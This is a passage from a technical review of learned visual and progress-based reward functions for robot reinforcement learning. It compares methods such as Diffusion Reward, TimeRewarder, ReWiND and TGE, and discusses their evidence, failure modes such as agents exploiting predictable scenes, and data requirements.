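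These tests involve the third kind of novelty, a new task, but the tasks are closely related to those in the expert videos. The arm and simulator are the same, and the videos included reaching for a target without a wall. Every agent also received the sparse task reward.

Only that reward specified the goal. Diffusion Reward receives frames but no instruction, so it gives a half-open drawer the same score whether the task is to open it or close it. On an unseen task, it can therefore only encourage movements that look skilled in general, such as bringing the gripper to an object.

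A comparison with AMP suggests that this kind of help can make a large difference. Huang and colleagues trained AMP's discriminator on closing a door, froze it, and used it to train an agent to open a drawer. They were surprised that it worked fairly well, and suggest that the discriminator had learned to recognise reaching for an object. Diffusion Reward did better, but the comparison covered only one pair of tasks. It also shows that a frozen discriminator can be somewhat useful on a related task when the agent also receives a task reward.

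Huang and colleagues used the learned reward to label existing recordings of a real robot's gripper pressing a button, then trained a policy on the recordings without further practice. The policy could press a button in a position not used in training, which is the first kind of novelty, and it succeeded far more often than one trained with VIPER's reward. The training algorithm, DrQ+BC, also copies the recorded actions, so the reward was again not the only training signal.

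### What happens without the task reward

Huang and colleagues removed the sparse reward on two Adroit tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, for which the model had expert videos. Performance dropped sharply. The drop was smaller on the door task, probably because an open door is an unfamiliar sight, so the exploration bonus partly rewards opening it.

*TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also tested Diffusion Reward without the sparse reward, training agents on eight Meta-World tasks. The agents failed to learn most of the tasks within two million steps. The agent learned the easiest task, closing a door, but then lost the ability. Chen and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their result agrees with what Huang and colleagues found on their own tasks.

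The evidence therefore supports only the claim that Diffusion Reward helps an agent find its first successes on a new task if something else detects them. For the saucepan lid, the builder would still need the gripper and proximity sensors in the new kitchen, or some other way to detect success. Neither group tested unseen tasks without a task reward, and the results on seen tasks give little reason to expect success without one.

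### Expert behaviour or just a predictable scene

Skilled behaviour can produce low entropy, but so can an arm that has stopped moving, just as a still arm can produce high likelihood in VIPER. Standardisation doesn't prevent a still arm from earning a high reward, because a scene that is more predictable than the expert videos gets a score above the expert average. In the example with a mean of −40 and a standard deviation of 10, a motionless scene with a raw score of −20 would get +2. If the agent stays there for 100 steps, it collects 0.05 × 2 × 100 = 10, ten times the reward for completing the task once.

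The opposite error also occurs, and the reward can fall just as the expert is succeeding. This happened on two door tasks, towards the end of the expert's own performance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble predicting how a door moves.

Results from another group fit this concern. In *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested Diffusion Reward on Control Suite tasks with altered backgrounds, scored out of 1,000. A one-legged hopper that had to stand scored 776 with Diffusion Reward and 646 with the ordinary task reward. A two-legged walker that had to walk scored 28 with Diffusion Reward and 640 with the task reward. A reward for predictability could produce this pattern, since standing involves little movement. But the bodies differ as well as the tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

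Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, object that likelihood and uncertainty mainly evaluate the video generator, while an agent needs feedback on the movement it actually made. Their model learns from successful recordings and receives a written instruction. Given the frames before a movement, it predicts how the scene should change, expressed as a vector in a compressed representation of the image. The reward compares this vector with the actual change. It multiplies the cosine of the angle between the two, *a*, by a measure of how well their lengths agree, *m*, and subtracts a further penalty for a wrong length:

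$$r = a\,m - 0.3\,(1-m), \qquad m = \exp\left(-\left|\ln\frac{\text{predicted length}}{\text{actual length}}\right|\right)$$

The result is then limited to values between −1 and 1. The table shows some cases.

| Movement | *a* | *m* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly as predicted | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right direction, twice as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Right direction, a tenth as far | 1 | 0.1 | −0.17 |
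| Opposite direction, right distance | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |

An arm that has almost stopped gets a negative reward here, however predictable the scene is. Zhang and colleagues report that the frozen reward led to less reward hacking than rewards based on progress, and to better policies, including on four real tabletop tasks. To keep the reward repeatable, the model always starts from the same noise and makes a single prediction. If experts pass an obstacle on either side, the model may predict the left route and penalise an agent that goes right, a problem that entropy rewards avoid.

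### Comparing the agent with a generated video

TeViR, the method of Chen and colleagues, generates a video of the task and rewards the agent for matching it. A diffusion model receives the first camera image and an instruction such as "Close a window", and generates eight key frames of the task from three camera angles. At each step, the method finds the generated frame most similar to the current camera images. The reward is higher when the match is closer and when the matching frame comes later in the video. The agent also receives an exploration bonus, and an extra point when the scene resembles the final generated frame closely enough.

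For example, if the agent's similarity to the fifth frame is 0.95, its reward before the bonus is 0.95 plus 0.125 for each of the four earlier frames, or 1.45. To stop the agent from skipping steps, the method compares it only with frames up to the furthest one it has reached, and unlocks the next frame when the similarity passes a threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested TeViR with and without the sparse task reward, on eight Meta-World tasks each time. With the sparse reward, TeViR learned faster than Diffusion Reward. Without it, TeViR did well on tasks where VIPER and Diffusion Reward mostly failed, although on some tasks, such as pressing a button, it became less stable and did not reach 100% success. This is better evidence than the Diffusion Reward results that a reward from video can replace the task reward.

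But none of the tasks was new to the generator. Chen and colleagues had recorded 30 expert videos of each task from each camera angle and trained the generator on them. They also chose the similarity threshold and the weight of each camera angle separately for each simulated task. In a new kitchen, a builder would have to choose these values without knowing which work.

The reward also depends on the quality of the generated video. When Chen and colleagues replaced one in eight generated frames with irrelevant or misplaced ones, success at closing a window fell from 96.7% to 56.7%. With two in eight replaced, it fell to 33.3%. Success at pressing a handle fell less at first, from 100% to 86.7%, and then to 26.7%. A generator is likely to make more such errors on an unfamiliar task.

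In two tasks on a real robot arm, TeViR reached 100% success, while agents with only a sparse reward reached 65% and 90%. In these tasks TeViR also received the sparse reward, which came from a classifier trained to recognise success, and people corrected both sets of agents during training.

### Generators trained on internet video

Internet video may include many examples of opening an object that never appears in a few hundred robot videos. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) uses models trained on such video to reward an agent without any expert recordings. Its method, TADPoLe, adds noise to the agent's current image and has a frozen image generator predict that noise twice, with and without a text prompt such as "a person standing". The reward has two terms, which increase with how much the text changes the prediction and how much it improves the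 prediction's accuracy. If the true noise in a pixel is 0.5, and the prediction is 0.2 without the text and 0.4 with it, the first term is (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04 and the second is (0.2 − 0.5)² − (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.08. Another version, Video-TADPoLe, scores short sequences of frames with a video generator, because a single image doesn't show speed.

The simulated humanoid and dog agents received no task reward. The humanoid scored 254 on standing, close to the 288 of an agent trained on the task reward. The agents did worse on walking, where the humanoid scored 146 and the dog 60, compared with 275 and 280 for agents trained on the task reward. Luo and colleagues had used the humanoid's standing and walking scores to choose the reward's weights, so those two results are less independent. They also warn that an agent may stay still because the image already matches the noun in the prompt.

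On ten Meta-World object-handling tasks, TADPoLe succeeded 50.6% of the time on average, compared with 25.0% for a method that measures how well image and text match. Luo and colleagues added a sparse success reward in these tests, so only the agents that struck poses or walked learned from the generator alone.

Internet video doesn't show how a particular simulator looks and moves. *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines AnimateDiff, a video generator trained on a large set of web videos, with a small model trained on 25 expert videos for each of seven Meta-World tasks. AnimateDiff makes the main prediction, and the small model adjusts it to match the simulator's look and motion more closely. The combination was used as a Video-TADPoLe reward on nine tasks, seven of which were not in the expert videos.

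The average success rate was 68.3% for the combination, 39.8% for AnimateDiff alone and 30.2% for the small model alone. On opening a door, one of the unseen tasks, the three rates were 65.6%, 0% and 31.1%. The 65.6% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points, which would fit two runs that almost always succeeded and one that always failed.

This is the strongest result on new tasks among the methods that use video generators, but the tasks were new only to the small model, since a large collection of web videos almost certainly shows people opening doors and drawers. The agents also probably received a sparse success reward on Meta-World, because Luo and colleagues followed the earlier set-up, which included one.

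Wang and colleagues' method, GenReward, uses training video from further outside the agent's own setting. They fine-tuned CogVideoX, a large pretrained video generator, on videos of real robots and used it to generate a goal video for a simulated Meta-World task. The agent was rewarded for behavior that resembled the video as a whole and for actions likely to lead to a key frame chosen from it. In the main tests, it also received Meta-World's dense, hand-written reward. Adding the generated goals raised the return from 398 to 822 on picking an object out of a bin, and from 154 to 814 on placing one on a shelf.

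The size of these gains is hard to explain. The agent receives the reward for similarity to the goal video every 128 steps in an episode of 256. The similarity is at most 1 and its weight is 0.01, so this reward can add at most 0.02 to an episode's return. The key-frame reward has an even smaller weight, 0.00001, but no fixed maximum. Wang and colleagues also tried goal videos in which objects jumped from place to place. The return on a pick-and-place task was 796 with normal videos, 574 with the faulty ones and 454 with the hand-written reward alone. Because the faulty videos still helped, some of the benefit may come from something other than an accurate depiction of the task.

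Other recent work avoids relying on every pixel of a generated video. *GenFlowRL* (2025) argues that distortions in generated frames destabilise reinforcement learning, and adapts AnimateDiff to generate only the paths of points on the object. For the saucepan, this would be the path of the lid through the air, which doesn't depend on the colour of the kitchen. *ViVa* (2026) turns a video generator into a value model, which predicts what will happen next and uses that prediction to estimate how well the robot is doing. It detected errors and tracked progress on three real-robot tasks, but it had not yet been trained on a large scale, and the paper leaves generalisation across tasks to future work.

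## Rewards that estimate progress through the task

A robot arm that stops moving can earn a high reward from VIPER or Diffusion Reward, because a still scene is easy to predict. A progress reward instead estimates how far through the task the agent is. Its labels come from the timing of the expert recordings, so nobody has to annotate the frames. If an expert takes ten seconds to lift the lid, the frame at eight seconds is presumably nearer the goal than the frame at three. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common way to label progress automatically, and notes that it assumes progress increases with time.

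### From one recording to rewards

Suppose a recording of the lid task has six frames. They show the gripper at rest, halfway to the lid, at the lid with open fingers, holding the knob, raising the lid just above the pan, and holding it high. Frame *t* gets the label (*t* − 1)/5, so the labels run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. A network trained on many such recordings learns to predict the label from the image. Its prediction for a new image *o* is a progress score V(o), and the reward for a step can be the change in that score:

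$$r_t = V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

The table applies this to an attempt in which the arm drops the lid and tries again, assuming that the network gives each scene the same score it had in the recording.

| Frame | Scene | Score | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gripper at rest | 0 | – |
| 2 | Halfway to the lid | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | At the lid, fingers open | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 4 | Holding the knob | 0.6 | +0.2 |
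| 5 | Lid just above the pan | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 6 | Lid back on the pan, fingers open | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 7 | Holding the knob | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 8 | Lid just above the pan | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 9 | Lid held high | 1.0 | +0.2 |

The rewards add up to 1 with or without the drop, so the arm gains nothing by dropping the lid and picking it up again. Some methods instead use the score itself as the reward at every step. If success ends the attempt, the arm may then collect the most reward by never finishing, as with the flat reward for touching the lid.

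### Distance to the goal in a learned representation

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learns a reward meant to carry over between bodies that work at different speeds. An encoder φ turns each frame into a vector. Training picks a frame from one video, finds its closest match in a second video (a weighted average of similar frames), and then looks for the closest match to that average in the first video. This last match should be the original frame. If the process starts at frame 3 and returns on average to frame 3.4, the loss is 0.4² = 0.16. This lines up videos by what happens in them, so the same measure of progress can apply to a fast expert and a slow one.

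The reward is a negative distance to the goal:

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2$$

Here *g* is the average vector of the last frames of all the recordings, and κ sets the scale. The reward stays negative until the agent reaches the goal, so waiting lowers the agent's total reward.

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL in a flat simulated world where an agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a zone. The agent's body was a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper with two arms. The long stick took 48 steps on average and the gripper 111, because the stick can push all the debris at once. For each body in turn, the researchers trained the encoder on 1,000 demonstrations from each of the other three, then trained a policy for that body on the learned reward alone. XIRL's reward worked better than those of the other methods they tested. Policies trained on it also needed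 no more practice than policies trained on the environment's own reward, which was the share of debris in the zone at the end.

This is the second kind of novelty, a new body on a recorded task, and the agent had no other reward. The medium stick is an easy case because its length is between those of two recorded bodies. The gripper is a better test because none of the recorded bodies could grasp anything.

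VIP removes the need for recordings of the task. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained it on Ego4D, a large collection of everyday human videos. They treat the last frame of any video clip as a goal and give a reward of −1 for every step before it. The value of a frame is then minus the discounted number of steps left. VIP represents this value as a negative distance between vectors, V(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖. Training pulls the vectors for the first and last frames together while keeping neighbouring frames' distances to the goal about one step apart.

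For a new task, a person supplies a picture of the goal, and the agent's reward is the change in V. Ma and colleagues split this change into two parts:

$$V(o') - V(o) = (1-\gamma)\,V(o') + \big[\gamma V(o') - V(o)\big]$$

The bracket is potential shaping, so the preference for the goal comes entirely from the first part, which is only 1% of the score when γ = 0.99. Errors in the scores can therefore change which policy is best. For example, if a covered camera gets the highest score, the best policy is to cover the camera and leave it covered.

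A planner that searched for actions with a high VIP reward solved about 30% of a set of simulated robot tasks, and about 45% when it could search for longer. With rewards from other pretrained representations, the longer search led to worse results, which Ma and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. VIP had no training data from the robots or their tasks, so both the second and third kinds of novelty apply. But the agent needs a picture of the goal, which someone has to produce in every new kitchen.

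VIP's training also has a mathematical flaw. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *TimeRewarder* that the loss, as implemented in VIP's published code, has no lower bound. Scaling all the distances by ever larger factors keeps lowering the loss without improving the representation. Useful representations do emerge in practice, but the loss doesn't guarantee them.

### Predicting the time between two frames

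TimeRewarder needs no goal picture. Its network receives frames *u* and *v* of a recording with *T* frames and predicts what share of the recording lies between them, with a sign for the direction:

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

In the six-frame recording, the target is 0.6 from frame 2 to frame 5, and −0.6 from frame 5 to frame 2. Training uses both orders, so the training data includes examples of a scene moving away from the goal. Training also samples short gaps more often, with a one-frame gap ten times as likely as a ten-frame gap, because the reward depends on small changes. While the agent practises, its reward for each step is the predicted distance from the current frame to the next.

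Unlike differences between two scores, these predictions don't necessarily sum to zero when the agent returns to an earlier scene. If the network predicts 0.21 for grasping the knob and −0.19 for letting go, the agent gains 0.02 in reward each time it does both. Training on both orders makes such errors less likely but does not rule them out.

Liu and colleagues trained TimeRewarder on 100 expert videos for each of ten Meta-World tasks, with widely varied starting positions. Agents then practised for 200,000 steps with TimeRewarder's reward and a sparse success reward. They almost always succeeded on nine of the ten tasks. TimeRewarder also beat Meta-World's dense, hand-written reward on nine tasks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the hand-written reward giving only weak guidance before the arm touches anything. The experts had performed every task, so the experiment involves only the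 first kind of novelty.

Without the sparse reward, no agent succeeded on any task within 200,000 steps, although the agents completed parts of the tasks. Longer training might have changed this. On current evidence, TimeRewarder, like Diffusion Reward, needs a separate signal that detects success.

Liu and colleagues also filmed people performing three of the tasks in the real world, with 20 videos per task. Success rates were low when TimeRewarder was trained on the human videos alone or on a single Meta-World video, but much higher when it was trained on both. Only the condition without any robot video tests a wholly new body, and it mostly failed. When 100 robot videos were available, the human videos made little difference to final success.

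### Shuffling the frames, and the clock problem

Large pretrained models can estimate progress without any training on the task, but they tend to rely on the order of the frames instead of their content. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a robot video and a description of the task, and asked for the percentage completed at each frame. When the frames were in order, the model's estimates rose steadily whether or not the robot succeeded. Their method, GVL, shuffles the frames so that the model has to judge each one by its content. The first frame stays in place as a reference, because many videos look just as plausible backwards.

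To evaluate GVL, Ma and colleagues introduced *value-order correlation* (VOC), which measures how well the order of the scores agrees with the order of the frames. It is Spearman's rank correlation, which for *n* frames without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its rank by time. If a model puts four frames in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. A perfect order gives 1 and a reversed one −1.

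A clock would get a perfect VOC on every video, because its reading rises with each frame even if the arm makes no progress. An accurate scorer can get a lower VOC, as in the attempt with the dropped lid, where the scores in the table have a VOC of 0.85 because they go down when the lid falls. A high VOC on successful videos is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises progress, unless the model cannot tell how much time has passed.

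Shuffling the frames removes the most obvious cue to how much time has passed. On 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, GVL's median VOC was only 0.12, and rose to 0.37 when the model first saw one example of the task. Ma and colleagues also used VOC to detect success, reasoning that frames from a failed attempt are hard to put back in order. In six simulated tasks, they counted an attempt as successful if its VOC was at least 0.5. Accuracy, precision and recall were all 71%. Since about half the attempts had failed, this method must have counted nearly three in ten failures as successes.

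A failed attempt can still have an obvious order, as when a gripper moves smoothly past the lid. Ma and colleagues mention wiping and stirring, where the same scenes keep recurring, so even a successful attempt can lack an obvious order.

### Rank agreement as the reward

*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of correlation as the reward. The method first trains a vision-language model to rank shuffled frames from expert videos, using the correlation between its ranking and the true order as the training target, and then freezes the model. Every 15 steps, the model ranks two different shuffles of the agent's latest frames, and the average correlation with the true order is the agent's only reward.

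The result always lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but it also doesn't reflect the amount of progress. An arm that goes from 10% to 12% of the task in 15 steps can get as high a reward as one that goes from 10% to 90%.

Maksyuta and colleagues tested the method on two Game Boy games, the puzzle game Catrap and the opening of Kirby. The table gives success rates. Rank2Reward is an earlier method that learns to predict which of two frames comes later.

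| Training reward | Catrap level 2 | Catrap level 4 | Catrap level 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Rank2Reward | 60% | 20% | 13% | Not tested |
| Rank-Then-Act, main result | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |
| Scorer trained on other Game Boy games | 100% | 47% | 60% | 20% |
| Scorer trained on Meta-World robot videos | 100% | 87% | 53% | 13% |
| Scorer trained on sofa assembly videos | 100% | 7% | 20% | 0% |

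The last three rows test the third kind of novelty, without any task reward. The results are surprisingly good, except for the sofa videos on the harder levels. The scorer probably rewards any sequence of events whose order is easy to recover, since it can't have learned from robot videos what counts as finishing a Catrap level. A character would then earn much more for moving steadily through the level than for pacing back and forth. This helps when steady movement leads to the exit, but in one case a scorer trained on a different level gave 0.66 to a character who walked straight into a dead end.

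In continuous control, Rank-Then-Act succeeded more often than Rank2Reward in a simulated maze. It also did better on selected Meta-World tasks when neither method used a discriminator, but methods with a discriminator did better still. Maksyuta and colleagues note that the scorer sometimes gave high scores to failed attempts that looked plausible.

### When a later frame is not nearer the goal

Some tasks require the robot to return to an earlier position. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches for a drawer, opens it, places an object inside and withdraws. The six frames can be labelled *o*₀, *o*₁, *o*₂, *o*₃, *o*₁ and *o*₆, with *o*₁ repeated because the hand looks the same on its way in and on its way out. Frame *o*₁ is four steps from the goal the first time and one step the second time, so a network given single frames learns the average, 2.5. The estimated steps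 remaining are then 5, 2.5, 3, 2, 2.5 and 0. The reward for each step is the decrease in this estimate, which gives +2.5, −0.5, +1, −0.5 and +2.5. The two negative rewards penalize necessary movements. Giving the network several recent frames can separate the two visits.

A pause causes a different error. If an expert waits at the lid for the middle half of a recording, the labels rise from 0.25 to 0.75 although nothing changes. A network that sees single frames predicts about 0.5 throughout the pause, so the agent gets a large reward for reaching the lid and nothing for waiting. A network that also sees the earlier frames could learn that waiting is progress. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues point out that real progress often has long plateaus during careful alignment and sudden jumps when a subgoal is complete.

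Retries are worse because a setback can get a higher label than the frame before it. Suppose someone uses the nine-frame attempt with the dropped lid as an expert recording. Elapsed time gives the raised lid in frame 5 a label of 0.5 and the dropped lid in frame 6 a label of 0.625, so the drop counts as progress. Recordings that end in failure also distort XIRL's reward, because their last frames shift the average that defines the goal. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studies XIRL under these conditions.

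Removing every recording with a mistake avoids the wrong labels but leaves no examples of progress being lost, so the network has to extrapolate when the lid falls. Its estimate may still be right. Zakka and colleagues filmed people moving pens between cups with nine different hands and tools, and XIRL gave a low reward to an attempt that ended with the pens outside the cup. TimeRewarder gave little reward to an arm that made the motions of opening a window without touching the handle, while VIP wrongly rewarded it. But these are single examples chosen for illustration.

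### Playing recordings backwards

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds artificial failures to the training data. Its network takes a written instruction and all the frames so far, and predicts the fraction of the recording that has elapsed, t/T. If the recording doesn't match the instruction, the target is 0. ReWiND also plays some recordings forwards to a random point and then backwards for a few frames, with the target falling during the reversed part. For example, a recording of a robot grasping a cup can be made to look as if the robot grasped the cup and then let go.

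Zhang and colleagues collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 Meta-World tasks absent from the training recordings. ReWiND's ranking of these attempts had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct ranking, which fell to 0.56 without the rewound videos.

Another of their tests shows the clock problem directly. When they gave the network the position of every frame in the video instead of only the first, the correlation of its scores with elapsed time (VOC) rose from 0.79 to 0.85 on successful videos of unseen tasks. But the correlation for ranking attempts by quality fell from 0.82 to 0.71, so someone choosing between the two networks by VOC would have picked the one that was worse at ranking attempts.

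ReWiND also trained policies on new tasks. The researchers recorded five demonstrations of each of 20 Meta-World tasks, and trained the reward on these and on a large collection of other robot videos. They then trained policies on eight unseen tasks for 100,000 steps each. The average success rate over the middle half of the results was 79%. New tasks are the third kind of novelty, although these were similar to the old ones. For example, one involved closing a door instead of opening it.

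The agents also had a policy already trained on the 20 recorded tasks, including the actions, and received a bonus for success. Agents with both of these but no progress reward hardly ever succeeded, so the learned reward made a real difference. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success from 12% to 68% on five tasks, two of which were in the training data. A person confirmed each success. Zhang and colleagues could not use the score for this because its range varied between unseen tasks.

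A rewound video is still a poor imitation of an accident. In the rewound video, the lid glides down onto the pan, and the fingers open once it is in place. In a real drop, the lid slips from closed fingers, falls quickly and may land on the floor, further from the goal than when the attempt began. Rewinding never produces some real accidents, and this remains a problem even if Zhang and colleagues are right that implausible rewound videos do no harm because the agent will never produce such scenes. TimeRewarder's reversed pairs also leave out these accidents, since every scene in them comes from a successful recording.

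Rank-Then-Act works poorly on reversed motion too. Maksyuta and colleagues joined forward and reversed pieces of expert videos into loops that made no overall progress. With one-second windows, the reward kept accumulating throughout the loop. Windows of three to five seconds mostly corrected this, while longer windows gave almost no signal during the loop.

### Recordings of real mistakes

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReSTEP, a dataset that contains real errors. It has 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours, of a robot turning over parcels and scanning medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Only 263 recordings contain a mistake, and every recording ends in success.

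The mistakes are very unevenly distributed. Human operators made a mistake in 18 of 1,953 parcel recordings and 66 of 959 bottle recordings. In another 244 bottle recordings, a policy controlled the robot and a person stepped in when necessary, and 179 of these contain a mistake.

Wang and colleagues turn the annotations into a reference curve. Progress rises steadily within each stage, falls during an error as fast as it had been rising, and then climbs again to the end of the stage. If progress is at 0.5 and rising by 0.01 per frame, an error that lasts 20 frames lowers it to 0.3. This is a convention rather than a measurement, because a slow, harmless slip lowers progress more than a quick drop does. The curve is still a better reference than elapsed time. They replace VOC with the rank correlation between the scores and this curve, so a scorer is no longer penalized for lowering its scores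 during an error.

They also introduce REMORA, a progress estimator that keeps a memory of earlier frames and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. If two levels seem plausible, it chooses the one closer to its previous estimate, which avoids sudden jumps between stages that look alike. They compared it with SARM, an earlier estimator, which they trained on the same reference curves. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contain a mistake, REMORA's average error was 3.3 percentage points and SARM's was 3.5, but SARM had the better rank correlation, 0.978 against 0.959. REMORA's advantage was clearer on the parcel task, with an error of 1.1 points against 1.8, but only one of the 196 test recordings for that task contains a mistake.

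These averages are weak evidence of how well either estimator handles errors. Marked errors make up only about 3% of the annotated bottle frames, so an estimator that ignored them could still have a low average error. The test recordings show the same two tasks as the training recordings, and Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores. Every attempt in ReSTEP eventually succeeds, so the dataset can't be used to test whether an estimator would give a high score to an attempt that fails. Some large reward models trained on data from many robots do learn from failed attempts.

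More expert recordings of the lid task would add few examples of lost progress. The robot's early practice is an easier source because the robot will drop the lid many times. Someone would then need to mark when each drop begins and whether the arm recovers.

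## How few expert recordings are enough

A reward learned from "a small dataset" can still depend on a lot of data, because the phrase doesn't distinguish between the number of expert recordings per task, the number of tasks or settings recorded, and the other data used to train the networks behind the reward. ReWiND, for example, used five demonstrations per task, but also a large collection of other robot videos.

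The table below compares these quantities for the main experiments, including three methods not mentioned earlier. AIME-v2 (*Overcoming Knowledge Barriers*, 2024) combines a VIPER-style reward with a pretrained model of how the robot moves. DVD (Chen, Nair and Finn, *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, 2021) classifies whether two videos show the same task. TGE (Qu, Li and Zhang, *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, 2026) needs only one expert recording.

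| Method and setting | Expert recordings per task | Tasks recorded | Other training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, Control Suite | 50 | 15 | None |
| VIPER, RLBench | 100 | 6 | None |
| Diffusion Reward, Meta-World | 20 | 7 | None |
| Diffusion Reward, Adroit | 50 | 3 | None |
| DIFO, ant in a maze | 100 | 1 | The learner's own practice |
| DRAIL, two-legged walker | 5 | 1 | The learner's own practice |
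| ReWiND, Meta-World | 5 | 20 | A large collection of other robot videos |
| DVD, simulated arm | 120 of the robot, 853 to 3,170 of people | 3 by the robot, up to 12 by people | 220,837 videos of people |
| AIME-v2, Control Suite | 10 | 1 | 2 million exploratory steps for each body |
| TGE, walking and running | 1 | 1 | About 1 million steps of mostly imperfect behaviour |

Recordings also differ in length. The 140 Meta-World videos used for Diffusion Reward contain 5,039 frames, or about 36 each. Ten 500-step Control Suite recordings contain as many steps as fifty 100-step Meta-World recordings.

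Large reward models rely on the most earlier data (last column). *Robometer* (2026) describes one trained on over a million recordings from 21 robot bodies, including failed attempts. Someone who adapts such a model with a few demonstrations still relies on all that data.

### Fewer recordings of a known task

Huang and colleagues trained Diffusion Reward on different numbers of expert videos from three Adroit tasks and tested it on the hardest task, hammering a nail. The agent still performed well with ten videos per task instead of 50. The sparse task reward defined success, so the videos only had to guide exploration.

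DIFO learned without a task reward. In the ant maze, its success rate fell from 80% with 200 recordings to 70% with 50 and about 20% with 25. The competing method that did best with 200 recordings dropped to 20% with 50.

Lai and colleagues ran similar tests on DRAIL, whose recordings include the expert's actions. With a single recording of 1,000 steps, DRAIL kept a two-legged walker's return above 4,500, while the other methods became unstable or dropped sharply. In the block-pushing task, DRAIL still succeeded over 80% of the time when the expert data was cut from 20,311 transitions to 2,000, but the other adversarial methods fell below 50%.

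The reduced pushing data still amounts to about 65 recordings, since each push takes about 31 steps. Walking probably needs fewer because one long recording shows many similar strides, whereas each push has its own starting position and target. The ant maze also varies the start and the goal, which may be why 25 recordings were too few there. A builder should therefore count the relevant starting positions and goals that the recordings cover, as well as the recordings themselves.

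In all these tests, the agent practised a task that the experts had recorded. The results show how little data a method needs to learn that task, but they do not measure generalisation to a new one.

### When a video model memorises its recordings

With few recordings, training a video model for too long can ruin the reward. *Overcoming Knowledge Barriers* describes VIPER-style models trained on ten recordings for 100 to 100,000 network updates. Up to 1,000 updates, the learned reward correlated well with the task reward across good and bad behaviour. With more training, this correlation disappeared.

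The cause was a few frames at the start of each expert recording, in which the robot lies on the ground. The overtrained model gave a high likelihood to everything in the recordings, including those frames. A robot that stayed on the ground then earned a fairly high reward, so an agent could hardly learn to leave that position.

The researchers stopped training after 500 updates for the Control Suite, and justified this by comparing the learned reward with the task reward. Anyone without a task reward would need recordings of known quality, including poor attempts, to choose when to stop. Held-out expert recordings would not be enough, because they too begin with the robot on the ground.

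AIME-v2 came close to expert performance on a running task with only five recordings. However, it had a model of the body's movements, pretrained on 2 million exploratory steps, and it imitated actions inferred from the recordings. Without this imitation, the VIPER reward did not reliably teach good behaviour. In another task, which involved swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, the agent drove the cart out of the camera's view because the unchanging image had a high likelihood and so earned a high reward.

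### One expert recording and a million imperfect steps

Robots often produce many mediocre recordings, which may include actions but have no scores. TGE uses a single expert recording, without actions, to decide which parts of this data are worth copying. Qu and colleagues train a diffusion model to remove noise from 32-step segments of the imperfect data. They then use its first half as an encoder, which turns a segment of states into a unit vector. Similar movements should get similar vectors, even though nobody has labelled any segment as good or bad.

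The method encodes every 32-step segment of the expert recording and the segment that follows each state in the imperfect data. For each imperfect segment, with vector *z*, it finds the *m* nearest expert vectors $z_i$ and calculates a reward:

$$r = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\left(1+\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

σ sets the scale. With σ = 1, two neighbours at distances of 0.1 and 0.3 give a reward of −0.18, and two at 1.2 and 1.4 give −0.83. The reward still ranks segments that are far from anything the expert did. Methods that compare how often the expert and the imperfect data visit each state have trouble doing this, because the expert's frequency is close to zero for all such segments. Implementations of TGE need the minus sign, which is missing from an earlier formula in the paper.

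A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the scored data, without further practice. Qu and colleagues tested two such algorithms, IQL and ReBRAC, on four simulated bodies. The table shows average scores across the four bodies, on a scale where the expert averages 109.5. "Random" and "medium" describe the quality of the imperfect data. DILO and PW-DICE are competing methods.

| Imperfect data | Expert recordings mixed in | TGE + ReBRAC | TGE + IQL | DILO | PW-DICE |
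|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 108.6 | 105.7 | 106.5 | 107.0 |
| Random | 30 | 98.9 | 48.9 | 90.2 | 81.6 |
| Medium | 200 | 112.4 | 95.0 | 98.4 | 83.2 |
| Medium | 30 | 106.8 | 69.5 | 66.7 | 71.3 |
| Medium | 0 | 79.7 | 68.9 | 62.7 | 69.9 |

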